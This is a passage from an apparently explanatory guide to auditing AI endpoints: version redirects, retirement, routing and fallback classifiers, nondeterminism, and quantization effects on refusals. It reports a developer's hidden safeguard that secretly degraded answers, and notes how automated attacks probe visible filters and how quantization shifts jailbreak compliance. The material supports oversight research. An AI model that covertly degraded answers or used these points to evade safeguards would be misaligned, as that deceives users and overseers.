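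Google had already redirected a dated identifier in 2025. It released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on 4 April and pointed that name to a newer preview, 05-06, on 6 May. On 26 June it pointed both names to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it later scheduled both names for shutdown on 2 December. By those dates, the March identifier pointed to the March model for 32 of its 242 days.

Google announced the May change the day it happened, in its release notes and a blog post, but users' programs received no error. In the Google developer forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another spent hours looking for a mistake in his own code. The responses he received listed the May model under modelVersion, although he had requested the March one. A third wrote that he would rather have the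 endpoint go offline, because he would then know immediately that something was wrong.

Some participants defended Google by pointing out that it had warned that preview models could change. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it does not help the many researchers who had read "03-25" as the name of a fixed version. One participant said that the maintainers of Aider, a programming benchmark, had found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun it to correct them.

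The redirect also did not apply everywhere at once. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported that on 7 May the free experimental endpoint, also labelled 03-25, still returned the March version's name. According to a reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, the March preview remained available through Vertex, Google's cloud platform. Two auditors who both wrote down "Gemini 2.5 Pro, 03-25" could therefore have tested different models, and their notes would show this only if they included the platform and the full identifier.

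A few lines of code can compare the returned version with the expected one before saving each answer, and stop the audit if they differ. With an alias, the returned name may differ from the requested one from the start, so the auditor should record the version returned on the first day and compare later versions with it. This check catches redirects that show up in the returned version name, but not changes to the weights made while the provider keeps reporting the old version.

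### A ten-week audit with sixty days' notice

Suppose an audit of Heron takes 70 days and its developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring it. If the notice arrives before day 10 of the audit, Heron will be retired before the audit finishes. A full repeat that starts when the first run ends would finish on day 140, so notice before day 80 would cut it short.

| Notice arrives | Heron retires | First audit | Repeat |
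|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 60 | Loses its last 10 days | None |
| Day 35 | Day 95 | Complete | 25 of 70 days |
| Day 70 | Day 130 | Complete | 60 of 70 days |
| Day 80 | Day 140 | Complete | Complete |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to the first row. A ten-week audit that began on 30 September, the day of Anthropic's notice, would end on 9 December, nine days after the planned retirement. To finish in time, the auditor would have had to start by 21 September, before the notice came out. Outsiders who want to check a published audit of that length can't repeat all of it either, even if they start on the day of the notice.

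An audit needs the live model only to collect answers, so the auditor can gain time by collecting them first and leaving the grading and statistics for later. It also helps to repeat a small part of each test in the first few weeks, while there is still time to find out why if the result is very different.

After retirement, anyone with the saved answers can grade them again, correct a mistake in the analysis or apply a new statistical test. They can also compare them with answers from another endpoint, such as a cloud platform that still offers Heron. But nobody can use the retired endpoint to ask a new question, try another setting or collect more answers to a disputed prompt.

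The size of the archive therefore limits every later comparison. If Heron's true accuracy is p, and an auditor compares n saved answers with m new ones from another endpoint, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is approximately

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

provided the answers are independent. Collecting more new answers shrinks only the second fraction. With p at 80% and 500 saved answers, the standard error can never fall below 1.8 percentage points. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% needs a difference of about twice that, or 3.5 points, before it flags the endpoint. With 5,000 saved answers the limit is about 1.1 points. Extra answers are cheap while the model is running and impossible to get afterwards, so it is worth collecting more than the original audit needs.

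For each request, the auditor should save the exact prompt, including the system prompt and any tool definitions, along with all settings, the time, the platform, the API version and the requested identifier. The auditor should also save the full response as the server sent it, because most programs discard the parts that contain the returned version and the system_fingerprint. If the endpoint offers token probabilities, the auditor should request as many as it allows, since nobody can reconstruct them later from a closed model's text. The auditor should save the grading code too.

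The auditor should keep all of this on their own storage. OpenAI plans to shut down two services on 30 November 2026, the feature that lets customers keep reusable prompts on its servers and its online tool for running evaluations, which is already read-only. An auditor who kept the only copy of a test there could lose the prompts before the model retires.

### Keeping retired models within reach

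Developers retire models mainly because running them ties up equipment. Anthropic says it retires models to secure capacity for new releases, and Google gave a similar reason when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI's reasons were "to improve reliability and simplify model selection", according to an email from the company that a user posted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. Demand for old models can also be very low. GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026*.

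These reasons are plausible, but retiring a model causes problems for other people. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. The simplest remedy is to keep models available for longer. That is expensive even when hardly anyone uses them, because the provider has to keep the weights in its processors' memory to answer requests promptly, and a newer model could be using that memory.

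A cheaper arrangement would give only researchers access to a model after its retirement. The developer could, for example, load an old model for one week every few months and run all their requests together. Some OpenAI customers may already be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but they have to arrange it with the sales team, and OpenAI does not list a price. That may suit a company that depends on an old model better than it suits a university group that wants to repeat one experiment.

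Preserving a model's weights costs much less than serving them, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but it has not set a date. It has also begun to interview models before retiring them, starting with a pilot on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its retirement it reports were mostly neutral. Such interviews record some behaviour, but an auditor can't use them to repeat a benchmark. An auditor could repeat one with the preserved weights if the developer also kept the serving software and settings. Without those, a revived model might answer differently from the one people used.

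Outsiders still have to trust the developer to load the right files, but escrow would reduce that dependence. The developer would deposit the weights and serving software with an independent organisation, which would run them for auditors under agreed conditions. A hash recorded at the time of the evaluation would show whether the deposited files were the ones evaluated. Escrow has serious drawbacks, though. A second copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and someone has to pay for machines that can run the model. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on who may use it and for what.

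Open weights solve the problem most completely, because a developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded. An auditor with enough hardware can rerun the same files years later under recorded settings. But the developer also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, or stop users from training away its refusals. Few developers of the most capable closed models are likely to accept those risks to make audits repeatable, so auditors of those models will probably have to rely on whatever they saved before the retirement date.

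## Trace what happens between the model's name and its answer

A fixed identifier specifies, at most, which weights a name refers to. Before those weights produce an answer, the developer's own software can send the request to another model, block it, rewrite the prompt or reduce the reasoning effort. Only some of these interventions show up in the response. Before attributing a difference in answers to the model, an auditor therefore needs to know which layers of software the request passed through.

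### Two products with the same weights

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse, which Anthropic lifts in some areas for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested some abilities on Mythos 5 and others on Fable 5, and the system card notes which configuration was used. Someone with an ordinary account who repeats a Mythos 5 test on Fable 5 is testing the same weights in a different serving configuration.

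The extra safeguards rely on classifiers that flag risky requests. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects they cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request, and the app tells the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason. API customers can opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then records which model answered.

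Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it had deliberately made the filters broad. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An auditor who sends harmless biology questions may therefore be testing Opus rather than Fable.

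The same weights can also get very different scores depending on what happens after a request is flagged. Anthropic reported in the launch post that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but reported in the system card that it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Both can be true because Anthropic ran the launch-post tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests, whereas a fallback lets Opus attempt them.

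Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, solves 80% of a set of 100 tasks without a filter. A filter flags 40 of them, which are no harder than the rest, and the fallback model solves 60% of those. The expected score is 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.6 = 72 if the fallback model answers the flagged tasks, and 60 × 0.8 = 48 if they are blocked.

Testing software can hide the reason for such a gap. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the Inspect package, warns that a refused task typically scores zero by default, the same as a task the model tried and failed. Inspect has an option to raise an error instead, so the auditor can count refusals separately.

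### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard that worked differently. When users asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train a model across many machines or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness without telling them. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch post did not mention the safeguard. Anthropic described it in the system card and has since replaced that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original in full.

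Anthropic named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the model's intermediate computations to push its answers in some direction. If h is the list of numbers at one point in the computation, the software replaces it with

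$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the steering vector and α sets how hard it pushes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the original ones alone. One common form adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, thin matrices of width 16 contain only 0.4% as many numbers, so a provider can keep them in memory and switch them on for selected requests.

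Prompt modification and steering change the serving configuration but not the weights, so a claim of identical weights remains true. With fine-tuning, the flagged requests reach slightly different weights, even if the original files still match their recorded hash.

Some press reports confused this safeguard with the fallback to Opus. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model". Anthropic notified users when it rerouted requests, and the hidden safeguard involved no rerouting. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, distinguished the two. The difference matters for an audit because a rerouted answer comes from another model, whose name appears in the response, while a weakened answer comes from Fable 5 and may look like an ordinary poor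 answer.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, but terms don't stop people who are willing to break them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's later explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It said an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and let it release the model sooner, with few false positives.

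*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains why silent safeguards are harder to probe. Automated attacks on a filter try many versions of a prompt and use each visible block to guide the next attempt. A slightly worse answer gives them much less to learn from. The essay also asks why Anthropic did not use secrecy against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater, if it works so well.

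Critics objected mainly that researchers could no longer tell whether a bad answer was deliberate. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". The essay adds that when a visible filter blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the developer can correct the filter, but users can't report a false alarm they never see. The filter's scope could also grow without outsiders noticing. Much AI safety research involves training models, so the researchers doing it could not know whether the safeguard applied to them. Publishing the policy in the system card did not solve this, since readers learned that Anthropic would weaken some answers but not which ones.

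Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests of this kind would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card on 11 June. It also warned that users might see more false positives. In a comment on the essay, one user reported being downgraded while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. He said the fallback model's answers were good enough that he would not have noticed the switch without being told.

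Outsiders had little time to measure the original safeguard. Access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. By the time Anthropic restored access, it had replaced the hidden safeguard with the visible one.

### What a general audit would have found

An auditor who sent Fable 5 a broad mix of prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. If the prompts resembled Anthropic's overall traffic, each had a 0.03% chance of triggering the hidden safeguard. By the formula for repeated attempts at a task, 1,000 prompts had a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and about 10,000 had a 95% chance. Even then, only one or a few of the thousands of answers would have been affected. An audit that used only school mathematics or encyclopedia text might never have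 triggered the safeguard.

The safeguard lowers an overall score by the share of prompts it affects multiplied by the loss on each. Anthropic did not publish the loss, so suppose the safeguard cut the success rate on affected tasks from 80% to 40%. On general traffic, the overall score would fall by 0.0003 × 40, or 0.012 percentage points. To detect that drop with 80% power and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor would need about 170 million answers each from Fable 5 and an unweakened copy.

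A benchmark of AI research tasks was far more exposed because it focuses on the subject the safeguard targeted. If the classifier flagged 60% of the tasks, the same loss on those tasks would lower the overall score by 24 points, from 80% to 56%. About 60 tasks on each side of the comparison would be enough to detect that drop.

But an outside evaluator had no unweakened copy to compare with, because only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, the natural choice. The evaluator would probably have published 56% as Fable 5's ability. In a safety assessment, that underestimate would be dangerous because it would make the weights look safer than they are. One reason to measure how well a model does AI research is to learn whether it could speed up the development of more powerful systems.

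### When the app changes and the API does not

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product's software.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
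| Earlier reasoning discarded in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt asking for shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the app seemed frozen. Claude Code displayed a message explaining the change, and users could restore the old setting, but most left it at medium.

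In the second change, Anthropic meant Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once after an hour's break, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made Claude Code clear the reasoning on every later turn, so the model continued its task without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and used tools oddly.

The new system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic had found no problem with it in several weeks of internal testing. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and it removed the instruction.

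Anthropic reported that the API was unaffected, which makes sense given where the changes were. Claude Code chooses the effort level, the system prompt and the parts of the conversation to send with each request. Customers who use the API directly choose these themselves. An auditor who tested Opus 4.6 through the API at high effort throughout March could have found no change at all, while many Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same weights. (The infrastructure faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 were different, because they arose in the systems that run the models.)

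Testing the app might not have exposed the problems either. A set of single questions would have missed the lost reasoning, which affected only sessions that a user resumed after an hour and then continued for several turns. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so an audit in those days would have found nothing. The brevity instruction caused only a 3% drop on the evaluation that revealed it. If that was a drop from 80% of tasks to 77%, an auditor would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version of the prompt to detect it with 80% power.

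Anthropic itself had trouble finding the causes because the changes affected different users at different times and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the reported problems. Some employees were using test versions of Claude Code, and Anthropic has since promised that more of them will use the public version. An outside auditor should likewise install the version that customers have and record its version number.

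### Routing at OpenAI

ChatGPT can choose between models for the user. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described a single system that switched automatically between an "Instant" model for everyday questions and a "Thinking" model for hard ones. OpenAI has since stopped Instant from switching to more reasoning on its Plus and Pro plans, but ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

That safety routing dates from September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote at the time that OpenAI had begun testing a system that might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to single messages, so one conversation could contain answers from two models. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but an auditor who relied on that would have had to ask after every message.

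The names in ChatGPT's menu are also less specific than API identifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, choosing "GPT-6" gives the user GPT-6 Sol at four of the thinking levels and GPT-6 Pro at the highest. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT to give more focused answers with less formatting, and 9to5Mac described the update as tuned specifically for everyday ChatGPT conversations. An auditor should not assume that the API serves the same version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

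Because of cybersecurity checks, the model that answers may depend on the account as well as the question. With GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, OpenAI began using the less capable GPT-5.2 to answer requests that looked risky. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the checks applied to whole accounts, though the company planned to check single requests instead in most cases. Two auditors could therefore send the same harmless prompt and get answers from different models if one of them had earlier asked about malware.

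OpenAI disclosed this policy but did not at first notify every user when it rerouted a request. Only a test version of its command-line tool showed notices, and OpenAI promised to extend them to its other products within days. Until then, users could find the responding model's name in the API request logs.

OpenAI's API has its own safeguards, which differ from those in its programming products. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the API may return the error code "cyber_policy", and OpenAI may temporarily suspend a customer's access to the model. According to the same page, the model behind an alias can depend on what access OpenAI has approved. Two customers could therefore send the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

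OpenAI added another kind of check with GPT-5.6. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, the checks may run on all its later requests, including ordinary ones. OpenAI planned to apply these restrictions across ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so testing one could affect the other. The checks slow down answers, and the user may choose to retry with the less capable GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI states that this option will not switch models without telling the user.

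Some users suspect that silent switches happen anyway. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one participant claimed that ChatGPT's label showed GPT-5.6 Sol while a technical field showed gpt-5.5-mini. Either a substituted model or a mislabelled field could produce this mismatch, and nobody in the discussion seems to have established the cause. An auditor who sees such a mismatch should report both names.

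### Probing each layer

An auditor can start by listing the layers on the route under test and deciding how to check each of them.

| Layer | What it can change | What to record | How to probe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | System prompt, effort, conversation history | App version, plan and menu settings | Run the same tasks in the app and the API, including a session resumed after a long break |
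| Router | Which model answers | Model name returned with every message | Mix easy, hard and sensitive questions; repeat on another account |
| Visible filter | Whether the request is blocked or sent elsewhere | Refusal category and every model attempted | Send harmless prompts in and near the filtered subjects |
| Hidden intervention | Prompt, internal computations or extra weights | Nothing in the response may show it | Compare matched tasks inside and outside the filtered subjects |

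An auditor needs separate results for the app and the API. When they differ, the auditor can try to reproduce the app's behaviour through the API by changing one setting at a time. Suppose Heron gets 70% in the app and 80% through the API at high effort. If the API score also falls to 70% at medium effort, the app's default effort probably explains the gap. If it stays at 80%, the auditor can next check the system prompt and how the app handles the conversation. Developers rarely publish an app's full configuration, so part of the gap may remain unexplained.

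Logging the returned model name catches most announced fallbacks, but the auditor has to read the whole response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier can interrupt an answer partway through. If the customer streams the answer and has turned on fallback, the fallback model continues from the text already written. The stream's opening message still gives the requested model's name, so a program that reads only that message would attribute the whole answer to the requested model.

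For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API can also send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, without the usual marker of a handoff. A separate list of attempts in the response still shows which model answered. The auditor should save that list and begin each test question in a new conversation.

A refusal's category helps explain a low score. Anthropic's current categories include "cyber", "bio" and "frontier_llm", the last for requests that could help develop competing models. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any of the three. The auditor should report refusals, fallback answers and answers from the requested model separately before combining them into one score. Inspect's fallback setting has no effect on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so the same test script can produce Opus answers on Anthropic's API and refusals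 on those platforms.

Risky-looking prompts may change how the provider treats the account, so it is safer to run the general prompts first, or to use separate accounts if the provider allows it. Repeating some of the general prompts at the end would show whether the treatment had changed. For tests that need genuinely dangerous requests, the auditor should first apply for the provider's trusted-access programme and record which restrictions it lifts.

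To look for a hidden intervention, the auditor needs pairs of tasks that require similar work in different subjects. One task might be to write a program that divides a weather simulation among 64 machines and recovers when one fails. The other would be to write a program that does the same for a language model's training run. Only the second task is in the subject that Fable 5's hidden safeguard targeted.

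Suppose the auditor runs 200 such pairs. In 158 of them the model solves both tasks or neither, in 30 it solves only the weather version, and in 12 it solves only the language-model version. If the subject made no difference, each of the 42 uneven pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The two-sided p-value is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{42}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{42} \approx 0.008$$

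so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The language-model versions might simply be harder, however. To check, the auditor can run the same pairs on a model without the suspected safeguard. If that model shows no such gap, an intervention becomes more likely, though the two models may still differ in what they learned about each subject.

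## Choose a reference and decide how much difference is acceptable

After identifying the layers of software a request passes through, the auditor chooses a reference to compare the answers with. The reference can be a local run of the published weights, the developer's own API, or answers saved at the time of the evaluation. Each can mislead, and even with a perfect reference, answers from an endpoint serving the evaluated model will not match word for word.

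### How a reference can be wrong

If a local run of the published weights gives the same answers as the endpoint, the endpoint probably behaves like those weights on the prompts tested. But the developer may have used different weights to get the advertised score, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The program that runs the weights also affects the results.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five serving engines (programs that load a model and generate text) and on a standard reference program, all at 16-bit precision and temperature 0 on the same type of processor. A small DeepSeek reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program but only 61.9% on the engine Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.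 Many gaps were much smaller, and Qwen3 30B's scores on the same problems were all within 0.1 points of each other. Pape and colleagues traced the gaps partly to the engines' default settings, which an auditor can correct, and partly to small numerical differences. Running the reference on a second engine can help an auditor check for such effects before blaming the endpoint for a gap.

The developer's own API is the natural standard for judging a reseller, but it also reflects settings the developer chose. *API-TAIL* reports that the developer of one Qwen model applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse words, on its own endpoint. When the test was calibrated without such penalties, it flagged the developer's endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. An auditor who used that endpoint as the reference without knowing about the penalty could wrongly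 flag a reseller that served the same model without it.

Only the saved answers that the evaluator graded can link an endpoint directly to the published results, but they are hard to get. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None came with question-by-question outputs for the tasks on which the claim rested. Saved scores without the text are a poor substitute, because a score also depends on how the final answer is extracted from the text. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the extraction rule raised a model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%. The auditor should therefore grade the old and new answers with the same code.

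### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same request should in theory always get the same answer. In practice the scores themselves vary slightly, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order in which they add. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

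$$(1230+4)+4 \;\to\; 1230+4 \;\to\; 1230$$

$$1230+(4+4) \;\to\; 1230+8 \;\to\; 1240$$

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded result. In the second, the two 4s together are just large enough. Real processors keep more digits, so their errors are much smaller, but a model performs billions of additions for every token. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer.

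The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its processors efficiently, a provider groups requests from different users into batches. When a batch is large, one processor core may add up all the numbers for a request. When it is small, the software may split the same sum among several cores that would otherwise be idle and then combine their subtotals. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on other users' requests.

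In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, argued that answers varied mainly because of batch size. A common explanation had been that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, it got exactly the same result each time. The result did change when it processed a row of numbers alone instead of in a batch.

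The company then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". If an auditor had saved one of those eight answers as the reference, more than 99% of the others would have differed from it, even though the weights and settings were the same.

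Thinking Machines Lab also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which are low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the kernels and 26 seconds with the ordinary software.

Batch size is one of several causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors also changes answers, especially those of reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give an early difference more time to grow. Another cause is prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier computations when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-use tasks one request at a time to rule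 out batch effects. Every repeat matched exactly with caching off, but when caching was on, a 16-bit Qwen model took a different path than it had without caching in 37% of tasks, and a 4-bit copy did so in 83%. Caching also changed which mathematics problems a model solved, but had no detectable effect on the overall score.

Some serving software now offers repeatable answers as an option. The engine SGLang, for example, adopted batch-invariant kernels, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The option is probably rare in commercial services because it is slow. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), switching a batch of 11 requests to the slower kernels cut the server's output by 56%, even though only one request needed a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* proposes checking only the requests that need repeatability and redoing tokens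 that fail the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls how the server groups requests. Until providers adopt something like this, auditors have to compare distributions of answers rather than single texts.

### Is a quantized copy the same model?

Quantizing a model to 8 bits makes almost no difference to its test results, so an auditor could almost ignore it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) quote an earlier study's description of one common 8-bit format as "effectively lossless across all model scales".

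Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found support for this in three small chat models. Kaya gave the models harmful requests and started each reply with a few words of compliance to see whether the model would continue. The 8-bit copies wrote exactly the same text as the 16-bit originals for only 7% to 35% of the requests, and the verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3% to 10%. But the verdicts changed in both directions, and no model's overall rate of harmful replies moved by more than 1.2 percentage points.

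Results for 4-bit copies depend much more on the model and the task. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 73.1% at 8 bits and 72.7% at 4 bits, while one with half a billion weights fell from 21.3% to 12.8%. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on four reasoning benchmarks and found no drop larger than 3.1 points.

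A quantized model can keep the same score while reasoning for longer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that low-bit models often use more tokens on problems that the original could already solve. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that failing to stop reasoning accounted for 52% of errors at 3 bits, compared with 26% at 16 bits. If the endpoint limits the number of tokens, the quantized copy may run out before it answers. If the endpoint limits time instead, the copy may do as well as the original because it generates tokens faster, as *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found.

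The caching results suggest that long conversations are also vulnerable, since the 4-bit copy diverged more than twice as often as the 16-bit model over tasks of about ten requests each. But those conversations were only thousands of tokens long, and an answer can diverge without being worse. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a quantized model would find a clause in a contract of several hundred pages.

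Safety results vary the most. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six small models. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a 4-bit copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model, whose quality score rose. Most of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, about the same as 8-bit copies.

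Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya tried 400 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.2 3B, and the share it complied with fell from 45.0% to 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so better recognition of harm doesn't fully explain the drop. Kadadekar had found that two 4-bit copies of the same model refused about 21 and 23 points less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts, graders and rounding methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that "Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits" is too vague a description to predict a refusal rate. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), one 4-bit format raised a model's compliance with harmful requests by 4.3 points and another lowered it by 3.7.

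Kaya investigated why. Random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, raised or lowered refusals but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the direction of the real rounding errors reversed the shift in refusals, and doubling the errors roughly doubled the shift. This suggests that the pattern of rounding matters more than the number of bits. All the safety studies cited here that report model sizes used models of at most about 7 billion weights, so the effect on much larger models is uncertain.

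The argument for treating a quantized copy as the same model is that it comes from the original weights by a fixed rule, without new training, and often scores the same. The original precision is also not always 16 bits. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format, so a 4-bit endpoint is the faithful one for those models. The argument against is that a user who relies on a published refusal rate needs that rate to hold, wherever the weights came from, and it can change a great deal even when capability scores do not.

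Both arguments are sound, because a 4-bit copy can be the same checkpoint, honestly labelled, and still lack the safety properties the developer measured. A reasonable default is to accept 8-bit copies of a model evaluated at 16 bits, and to accept a 4-bit copy only if someone has tested that build.

### A set of honest configurations

Honest providers differ in other settings besides precision. Suppose two companies honestly serve Heron, the invented model from earlier sections. The first uses no system prompt, and 30% of Heron's answers contain a bulleted list. The second adds a short prompt asking for plain prose, which cuts the share to 10%. An auditor who pooled answers from both would get a reference of 20%. With 200 answers from each company, a test against that reference would usually flag both.

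The auditor should instead list the configurations that count as honest and compare the endpoint with each one. If C is that set, and P with the subscript c is the distribution of answers under configuration c, the null hypothesis becomes

$$H_0:\quad Q = P_c \ \text{ for some } c \in C$$

where Q is the endpoint's distribution, as before. The test must keep its false-alarm rate low for every member of the set, including the one that looks most suspicious. This costs power, because each configuration added to the set is one more pattern that a cheaper model could happen to resemble.

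Deciding which configurations belong in the set is partly a matter of judgement. *API-TAIL* includes 8-bit copies and one family of 4-bit formats but sets aside endpoints that use another 4-bit format. An auditor checking whether customers get the model they pay for could reasonably do the same, but one checking whether a published refusal rate still applies needs a smaller set, since a system prompt or a 4-bit copy may change refusals even when the provider is honest about both. Either auditor should fix the set before looking at the endpoint's answers, because otherwise it is too easy to explain away a suspicious result by adding a configuration that would account for it.

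### Testing for equality and testing for equivalence

Even with the right set, an endpoint serving the evaluated model may differ very slightly from every configuration in it. The null hypothesis of an equality test is that there is no difference at all. The test by Gao and colleagues, explained in the next section, is of this type. With enough answers, an equality test will flag any real difference, however small. If a reference refuses 98.0% of harmful prompts and an endpoint refuses 97.8%, a test with about 81,000 separate prompts for each will detect the gap 80% of the time. With a million each, detection is practically certain.

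Such sensitivity helps a provider check whether a cost-saving change has harmed a model. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, detected an accuracy loss of 0.79 points in a Llama model, with a p-value of 0.002%. But the p-value measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is.

Nor does a high p-value show that two models are the same. To show that they are close enough, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large:

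$$H_0:\quad |\Delta| \ge m$$

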